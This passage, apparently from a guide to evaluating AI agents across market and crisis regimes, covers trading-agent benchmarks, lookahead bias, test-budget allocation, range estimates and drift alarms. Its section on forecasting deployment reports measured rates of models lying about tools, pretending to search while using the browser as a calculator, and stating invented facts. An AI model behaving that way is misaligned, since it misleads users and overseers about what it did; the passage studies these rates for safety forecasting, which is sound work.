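Charts of the agents' losses in 2008 show that FinMem's portfolio, trading shares in the tractor maker Deere, fell almost 75% from its peak, while the S&P 500 fell about 50%. Deere's own share price would have been a fairer comparison than the index. Li and colleagues set FinAgent's trading preference to "aggressive", so its behaviour in a crash partly reflects that setting.

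### One bear year

Applying the rule to the S&P 500's closing levels gives four bull years (2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023), 15 sideways years and one bear year, 2008, when the index fell 37.6%. The bear scores therefore all come from one period, however many stocks the agents traded. We can infer almost nothing about the next bear market from the gap of 0.10 between FinAgent and buy-and-hold. FinMem's gap of 0.69 is more striking, but it comes from the same crash.

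Under the rule, 2022 was almost a second bear year. The index fell 19.95%, from 4,796.56 to 3,839.50. The year would have qualified if the index had closed just over two points lower on the last day.

Suppose buy-and-hold's Sharpe ratio in 2022 was −0.8 (an invented figure) and each year has equal weight. Lowering the threshold for a bear year to 19% would change buy-and-hold's bear score from −0.28 to −0.54. Its sideways score would rise from 0.48 to 0.57, close to its bull score of 0.61. The agents' bear scores could rise or fall, depending on how they did in 2022.

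Which years count as bull years also depends on the rule. In 2009 the index rose 19.7% between the first and last trading days, so Li and colleagues counted the year as sideways. Annual returns usually start from the previous year's last close, which would make the rise 23.5% and 2009 a bull year.

Investors normally apply the 20% threshold to a fall from a peak rather than to a calendar year. That definition gives three bear markets between 2004 and 2024, and the number is again sensitive to the threshold.

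| Peak to low point | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2009 | 57% |
| February to March 2020 | 34% |
| January to October 2022 | 25% |
| September to December 2018 | 19.8% |
| April to October 2011 | 19.4% |

A threshold of 19% would give five bear markets instead of three. Both definitions select periods by their outcomes, so they favour an agent that always expects a crash.

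### What a calendar year hides

The bear market that began in 2007 ended on 9 March 2009. The index fell 27% from the first trading day of 2009 to that date, then rose 65% by the end of the year. An agent could have lost heavily in the fall and missed the recovery, and FINSABER would have recorded both mistakes under "sideways". The same label covers 2020, when the market lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and still ended the year higher.

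Wang's agents sold during the 2020 crash and bought back late, which an annual score can miss. Stocks made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June, prices had regained most of their losses, but the agents had raised that share to only 42%. To detect this pattern, an evaluator needs the dates of the fall and a record of the agent's daily holdings.

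### What newer models have done

FINSABER's long tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. Wang tested six models in 91 runs. Most of the models were much newer than GPT-4o-mini, but none was among the largest available. Each agent made decisions once a week and could hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56. Its uninvested cash earned interest. The table gives average returns for four of the models when Wang hid company names and dates. The 2026 period ends on 11 November.

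| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| SPY | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, mainly because they had only 44% of their money in stocks on average that year. They also held a lot of cash in the other two periods, which cost them when prices rose. The 2022 result looks like the opposite of FINSABER's, but it may not mean the newer models handle a falling market better, because FINSABER's agents traded one stock at a time and earned no interest on cash.

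Wang split each agent's return into the part earned by holding the market or well-known types of stock and the remainder, called *alpha*, which is the usual measure of skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Li and colleagues had also found no significant alpha for FinMem or FinAgent. Wang also replaced each stock the agents bought or sold with a random one from the same industry, and the agents' choices did no better than the random ones.

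An agent that always keeps half its money in cash will usually do well in bear markets and badly in bull markets without recognising either. To test whether an agent adapts, an evaluator should therefore compare it with a fixed mix of stocks and cash that has the same average share in stocks.

Wang's experiments with simple rules also show that a rule that helps in one bear market can hurt in another. On a smaller list of nine stocks and funds, he told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash. This raised its return by 24 percentage points in 2022, when prices fell for most of the year, and lowered it by 25 points in 2020, when they crashed and recovered. In a related test with three models, letting agents bet on falling prices raised returns by 9 points in 2022 and lowered them by 14 in 2020.

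Chance also greatly affects the result of a single run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. An evaluator therefore needs to run each model several times before ranking the models.

### Models that remember the crash

A language model's training data may cover the period on which it is being tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% the day after it announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model that recommends Kodak when given the original headline may be drawing on training data about the rise rather than predicting it.

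Wang measured this kind of memory by asking models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without giving them any data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06.

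*DatedGPT* (2026) estimates how much a model's memory of later text inflates its trading results. It compares stock picks made from news by models trained only on text available at the time with picks by models that had also seen later text. Seeing later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third showed no such pattern.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to stop models from trading on memory. Their method prompts a model to recall how a stock moved, then reduces the influence of that recollection on its decision. Across five small models, the largest average correction to returns from 2010 to 2020 was −67.1%. The models could not remember 2025, and results for that year changed little for the three larger ones, which suggests that the method mostly removed memory rather than skill. It also raised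 the correlation between eleven models' rankings on old data and on 2025 data from 0.78 to 0.85.

A model's memory of a period does not necessarily help it trade in that period. Wang found that showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts. Across models, runs with real names and dates returned only 1.3 points more than runs without them, and the agents given this information mostly just held more stock. These results suggest that memory had little effect on Wang's test, but an agent with a different prompt or task might use its memory more.

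The FINSABER paper acknowledges that its models may have seen the test data, but argues that this would have helped the agents and so can't explain why they did badly. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison with buy-and-hold, but not of the comparison between regimes, because a model may remember some years much better than others. People have written a great deal about the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so models may best remember the regimes that an evaluator most needs to replay.

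Hiding names and dates reduces the problem without removing it, since a model might recognise March 2020 from the price movements alone. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, use four levels of concealment for Chinese stocks and give the agents no news, only prices and figures calculated from them. An evaluator can also restrict the test to dates after a model's training data end. *FinCutBench* (2026) helps locate that date by testing a model's financial knowledge month by month and looking for a decline in accuracy. But Li, Wang and Ma point out that the remaining period is usually too short for reliable conclusions.

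A replay's data can also reveal the future to the agent. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 PM close can read headlines published that evening. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. With news matched by date, it earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When the test released each headline only after its publication time and delayed the trade until the next morning, the rule lost 0.07%.

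Wang also checked for such leaks by replacing all prices and news after a chosen day with random values and seeing whether this changed anything the agent had been shown up to that day. When he planted leaks, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the agents didn't trade on any of the chosen days. After he moved the check to days when they did, it caught all 48 leaks.

### Live tests

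In a live test, agents trade as events happen, so they can't have memorized the outcome, but they meet only the regimes that occur during the test. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. All 21 made money on US stocks, with gains of 1.8% to 6.3%, while the S&P 500 rose about 5%. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. With only 50 days of data, the standard error of each ratio is about 2.2, which is larger than the gap between the best model and the worst. Differences between models can be estimated somewhat more precisely, because all the models traded on the same days.

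The closest the test came to a crash was on 10 October, when Tesla fell over 5% and every agent lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had already moved money into cash, but its total gain of 1.95% was the second lowest. The models also traded on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections and interest-rate changes. Their Sharpe ratios there had almost no correlation with their Sharpe ratios on stocks. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket.

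Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, introduced Agent Market Arena, a live test of four agents, each running on five models. They reported results for August and September 2025 and concluded that agents consistently beat buy-and-hold. A count across the 20 combinations of agent and model does not support that conclusion.

| Asset | Buy-and-hold return | Combinations that earned more |
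|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |

The agents mostly beat buy-and-hold on the one asset that fell. We would expect this from agents that often stay out of the market or bet against it, whether or not they can tell when prices will fall. All five successes on Ethereum came from a single agent, HedgeFundAgent, which got identical results with every model, so they count as one success. The same agent lost 29% on Tesla.

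*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest record of live agent trading so far. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents, all running the same model, traded their users' real money for 21 days in a market of 12 joke cryptocurrencies. A second group, mostly using simulated money, traded from June to August. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money.

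None of these tests includes a bear market in stocks, meaning a fall of at least 20% from a peak. A live test that ran only in 2026 could not have included one by mid-November, because the largest fall in SPY from a peak between 2 January and 11 November was 8.9%. Over the two decades that FINSABER covers, bear markets began about once every seven years, so a 50-day test has roughly a 3% chance of including the start of one. Developers replace their models much more often than that, so few models will trade live through a bear market. A simulated market can supply falls that are absent from every model's training data.

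## Combining the evidence into one estimate and revising it in use

After testing an agent in each regime, a shop still has to decide how much weight to give each result. If half the requests in a suite came from crises, the refund agent would average 84% on it, although its long-run average is 96.7%.

To compute a *stratified estimate*, the evaluator averages the scores within each regime, multiplies each average by that regime's share of deployment, and adds up the results. The number of tests in each regime then affects the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it.

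The scores and the shares usually come from different sources. Replayed requests supply the score for ordinary months, and stress scenarios the score for crises. The shares can come from the shop's own records, but two years of records will probably contain no crisis. The evaluator can also ask experienced staff how often crises begin and how long they last. If they say every 5 to 30 years, for four to six months, the crisis share is between 4 months in 360 and 6 in 60, or about 1% to 10%.

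Data from elsewhere can also help if the work is similar. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used 100,000 conversations that people had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, then counted how often the models misbehaved. On average, the rates were within about a factor of three of those in real use. But old chats contain little of the work that agents do, and for six kinds of failure connected with that work, such as misreporting what a tool had returned, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

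### Dividing a test budget between regimes

Suppose the shop can afford 1,000 test episodes. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most precise overall estimate by making the number of episodes in each regime proportional to

share of deployment × standard deviation of scores within the regime

For a pass/fail result, the standard deviation is √(success rate × failure rate), which is 0.14 in ordinary months and 0.46 in crises. Multiplying these by their shares of deployment gives 0.133 and 0.022, so crises should get 0.022/0.155, or 14%, of the budget, which is three times their share of deployment.

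| Division of the budget | Crisis episodes | Standard error, overall | Standard error, crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deployment | 48 | 0.54 points | 6.6 points |
| Neyman | 141 | 0.49 points | 3.9 points |
| Equal | 500 | 0.60 points | 2.0 points |

A shop that also wants a precise estimate for crises can run more crisis episodes than Neyman's rule allocates. With 300 crisis episodes, the standard error would be 2.6 points in crises and 0.52 points overall, which is still lower than the proportional suite's overall error. The shop must reweight the results by how often each regime occurs, because the raw average of the Neyman suite is only 94.1%. It should also spread the crisis episodes over many simulated crises.

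The rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows before testing. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes estimating them from a small pilot and then dividing the rest of the budget. *TS-Neyman* (2026) presents a method that updates the estimates as results arrive. However, a small pilot can give misleading estimates. The refund agent would have a 36% chance of passing all 50 episodes of a pilot in ordinary months. If it did, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the rule would assign no further tests to ordinary months, which make up 95% of deployment.

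Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, avoid this by adding a constant to each standard deviation. They have a smaller model answer every question ten times, group the questions by how much its answers disagree, and use its consistency to guess how variable the larger model's scores will be. In their experiments, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer expert labels on average. They also proved that the estimate is unbiased for the pool of questions, though the proof doesn't cover regimes missing from the pool. The result holds however the evaluator forms the groups and divides the budget, provided every group gets at least one test.

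Testing error is also often smaller than the error from uncertainty about the crisis share. A two-year record gives that share a standard error of nearly 12 points. Because success is 28 points lower in crises, this alone gives the overall estimate an error of about 3.3 points, more than six times the error from 1,000 well-divided tests.

### Reporting every answer that fits the evidence

A quantity is *partially identified* if the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range, but even unlimited data of the same kind would not narrow it to a single value. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes this problem from statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and argues that partial identification is often the larger problem.

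For the refund agent, let *c* be the crisis share of the time spent in known regimes and *s* the agent's success in crises. Let *u* be the share of all time spent in unseen regimes and *v* its success there. Then

overall success = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *c*) × 98% + *c* × *s*] + *u* × *v*

Suppose *c* is between 1% and 10%, *s* is 70%, *u* is at most 3%, and *v* could be anything. The lowest result comes from frequent crises and complete failure in unseen regimes:

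0.97 × (0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70%) + 0.03 × 0% = 92.3%

The highest comes from rare crises and complete success in unseen regimes:

0.97 × (0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 70%) + 0.03 × 100% = 97.8%

The shop probably doesn't know *s* exactly either. If it ran 50 simulated crises, scored one random request from each, and the agent got 35 right, the 95% interval for *s* would run from 55% to 82%. Overall success would then lie between 90.9% and 97.9%. Because this range depends on the interval for *s*, it holds with only about 95% confidence, and only if the simulated crises resemble real ones.

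### Choosing what to measure next

The shop can recalculate the range as if it had learned one input exactly.

| What the shop learns | Overall success | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 90.9% to 97.9% | 7.0 points |
| Success in crises is 70% | 92.3% to 97.8% | 5.4 points |
| Crises take 4.8% of the time | 93.1% to 97.3% | 4.2 points |
| There are no unseen regimes | 93.7% to 97.8% | 4.1 points |

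Unseen regimes contribute most to the width of the overall range, but no measurement can rule them out. The realistic ways to narrow the range are to simulate more crises or get better information about the crisis share. Running 200 simulated crises instead of 50 would narrow the range to about 6.2 points. If records from other shops narrowed the crisis share to between 2% and 7%, the range would shrink to 5.6 points, and getting those records may well cost less than running the extra simulations.

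The most useful evidence to collect next also depends on the decision. If the shop will use any agent that averages over 90%, it can already decide. If it requires 92%, learning that the success rate in crises is 70% would be enough to decide, even though that input contributes least to the width of the estimate's range.

To compare two agents, the shop should calculate a range for the difference between them, since both will face the same crises. In known regimes, the rulebook agent averages between 95.2% and 97.7%, and the precedent agent between 95.4% and 95.9%. These ranges overlap, but when both agents face the same share of crises, the rulebook agent scores between 0.2 points worse and 1.8 points better, so it is the safer choice on this measure. Unseen regimes could shift this difference by up to three points either way.

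### Ranges or probabilities

Many researchers dislike reporting a range. Manski, who has argued for ranges since the 1990s, thinks the preference for exact answers produces "incredible certitude", meaning precise conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. One form is "wishful extrapolation", such as assuming that an agent will do as well in an unseen regime as in the known ones. He also argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on conclusions drawn from weak ones. For example, a vendor and a buyer who disagree about exactly how common crises are might both accept that the share of crises is between 1% and 10%.

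The Bayesian alternative is to give each unknown a prior distribution and calculate a distribution for overall success from these. The best argument for it is that a range doesn't show how much less likely its ends are than its middle. Overall success falls to 90.9% only if crises take up 10% of the time, the agent succeeds in 55% of crisis requests, and it fails every request in unseen regimes that take up 3% of the time. If the four inputs were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges, the chance of a result below 92% would be well under 1%. A shop that planned for the bottom of the range might hire staff it would almost never need. The range also depends on judgement, because somebody had to choose 10% instead of 15% as the upper limit for time spent in crises.

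But the inputs may not be independent. A shop with unreliable suppliers could easily have more crises, worse crises and more kinds of crisis, which would make the bottom of the range more likely. The result also depends heavily on the prior when there have been few spells. Suppose Ana's prior counts as much as having seen one crisis begin in 200 ordinary months, and Ben's counts as much as having seen one begin in 50. They see the same records and agree that crises last five months on average.

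| Record | Ana's estimate of the crisis share | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 24 ordinary months, no crises | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 240 ordinary months, 2 crises | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 1,200 ordinary months, 12 crises | 4.4% | 4.9% |

After two years, Ben's estimate is still almost three times Ana's, and each estimate mostly reflects that person's prior. They would need about a century of records to come close to agreeing. They might never agree about unseen regimes. If Ana assumes the agent will succeed half the time in those regimes, no record of the known ones can confirm or contradict her assumption.

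The shop should therefore publish the range first. If it needs a single figure, for example to price insurance, it can add Bayesian estimates from at least two priors that reasonable people hold. If the estimates lead to different decisions, the shop knows it is relying on judgement.

### Checking a forecast against real use

OpenAI has published detailed comparisons between its pre-release estimates and what happened afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted how many of the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. They revised their forecasts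 after the release but froze them before looking at those results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Earlier model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
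| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The forecast caught a threefold rise in lying about tools, but it predicted a fall in the browser trick, whose rate actually more than tripled. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, though they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

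The researchers then used the real data to trace the errors. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies from its own conversations and compared them with its original replies. Because the conversations were of the same kind, any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspected that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of the next model's replies would break the harassment policy, but warned that such estimates sometimes had significant biases.

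Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, the share of acceptable replies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

A shop could correct its estimate for ordinary months in the same way within a few weeks. To correct its estimate for crises, it would have to wait for the next crisis, and a correction learned in ordinary months might not apply. Data from two weeks in March are also a poor guide to December. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next.

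### Noticing when the estimate stops holding

An estimate needs revising when the agent or its environment changes, so the shop has to keep checking for such changes. A standard method is a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart. Staff review a random sample of incoming requests and keep a running total. They add eight points for each wrong decision by the agent and subtract one for each correct decision, but never let the total fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level.

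The points reflect how much each result raises or lowers the odds of a crisis. A wrong decision is 15 times as likely in a crisis as outside one (30% against 2%), while a correct decision is about 0.7 times as likely (70% against 98%). The natural logarithms of those ratios are 2.71 and −0.34, which are in a ratio of about eight to minus one.

The alarm level sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures false alarms by the *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm occurs.

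| Alarm level | Requests reviewed per false alarm | Requests reviewed before detecting a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1,100 | 8.6 |
| 23 | 20,600 | 13.7 |

Each step up the table delays detection by about five more requests and makes false alarms roughly 20 times rarer. If staff review ten requests a day, a level of 15 gives a false alarm about every 16 weeks and detects a crisis within a day on average.

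If the total did not stop at zero, bad decisions in a crisis would first have to cancel out years of good ones. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations, where a detector that restarted regularly was much faster than one that kept its whole history.

Running many checks at once makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs 20 independent checks a day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 18% of days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers then start to ignore or disable alarms. In its simulations, requiring stronger evidence for each alarm greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect.

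All this assumes that staff can quickly tell whether a decision was wrong. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor that received outcomes immediately raised the alarm soon after a model began to get worse. When outcomes arrived a week late, so did the alarm, and when they arrived a month late, it never went off during the 20-step simulation. The shop can avoid some of this delay by running the Hamilton filter on its late-parcel data, which doesn't depend on outcomes, but that filter won't detect a fault in the agent itself.

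An alarm doesn't identify its cause, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that a change in the mix of cases alone can set one off. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent in live use whose scores jumped by 0.34 standard deviations seven weeks after its developers had last updated it. The records were not enough to tell whether an update had taken time to show its full effect, somebody had made an unrecorded change, or the people using the agent had changed.

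### Deciding in advance what to do

The shop should choose its responses before an alarm goes off. As shown earlier, a day of using the quick method during a carrier failure causes 30 extra failures, and a day of needless caution causes four. Caution is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the carrier has failed exceeds 4/(4 + 30), or about 12%. If the shop had applied that rule to the filtered probabilities in the late-parcel example, it would not have acted in October, when the probability was just under the threshold at 10.6%, but would have acted in November, when it was 67.5%.

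It also helps to have a response between doing nothing and changing the agent, such as alerting a person. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares a system that has this option with one that can only retrain or carry on. On one data stream, over 30 runs each, the system that could alert a person retrained 60 times before the researchers introduced a change, while the other retrained 510 times. Some of that retraining may have been justified, because the data were already changing.

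If staff take over every late-parcel claim during a crisis, the shop won't learn how the agent would have handled them, and may lack the evidence it needs to end the fallback. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the same problem for developers who release updates on test results alone, and recommends running a full experiment on a random share of those updates. The shop could let the agent draft decisions on a random sample of claims while staff make the real ones. This would add evidence about how the agent performs in crises, at little risk to customers.

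*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) suggests introducing a new system in stages, which would also suit an agent returning from a fallback. The system first runs on replayed cases, then on live cases where its choices have no effect, and then only on low-risk tasks with people available to take over. The last stage is a randomised comparison. The shop should set the pass mark for each stage before it starts.

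### Adding new incidents to the suite

During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved the model before restoring limited access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted first period of internal use for a later, more capable OpenAI model, with monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work.

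A shop can likewise turn each new type of incident into a set of tests with varied details. The new tests will lower the raw score, so the shop should weight them by how often it expects such incidents, not by how many tests it wrote.

Discovering a new regime is not by itself a reason to reduce the allowance for unseen ones. In the earlier Good–Turing example, the estimated chance that the next incident would be of a new type was 6/40, or 15%. If the next incident is of a new type, the estimate rises to 7/41, or 17%.

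The shop can also use a real crisis to check its simulations. If the success rate varies between crises with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a result of 62% is consistent with a simulated average of 70%. A result of 40% would suggest that the simulation is too easy, and the shop should rebuild it before trusting the old range again.

### What to report

A short report can contain everything a reader needs to challenge the estimate. This one is for the refund agent, after two quiet years.

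| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of requests resolved correctly, averaged over time |
| Regimes covered | Ordinary months; crises in which a carrier or large supplier fails |
| Spells in each | One ordinary spell of 24 months; no real crises, 50 simulated |
| How labels were made | Share of customers' first messages that mention a late parcel; simulated crises labelled in advance |
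| Success in each regime | Ordinary 98%; crisis 55% to 82% |
| Source of occupancies | Staff judgement: a crisis every 5 to 30 years, lasting 4 to 6 months, or about 1% to 10% of the time |
| Allowance for the unseen | Up to 3% of the time, with any success rate |
| Result | 90.9% to 97.9% |
| Conditions that void the estimate | A new version of the agent, its instructions or its tools; a new carrier or returns policy; review by staff taking more than a day; many more requests in crises than in ordinary months; any incident that fits neither regime |
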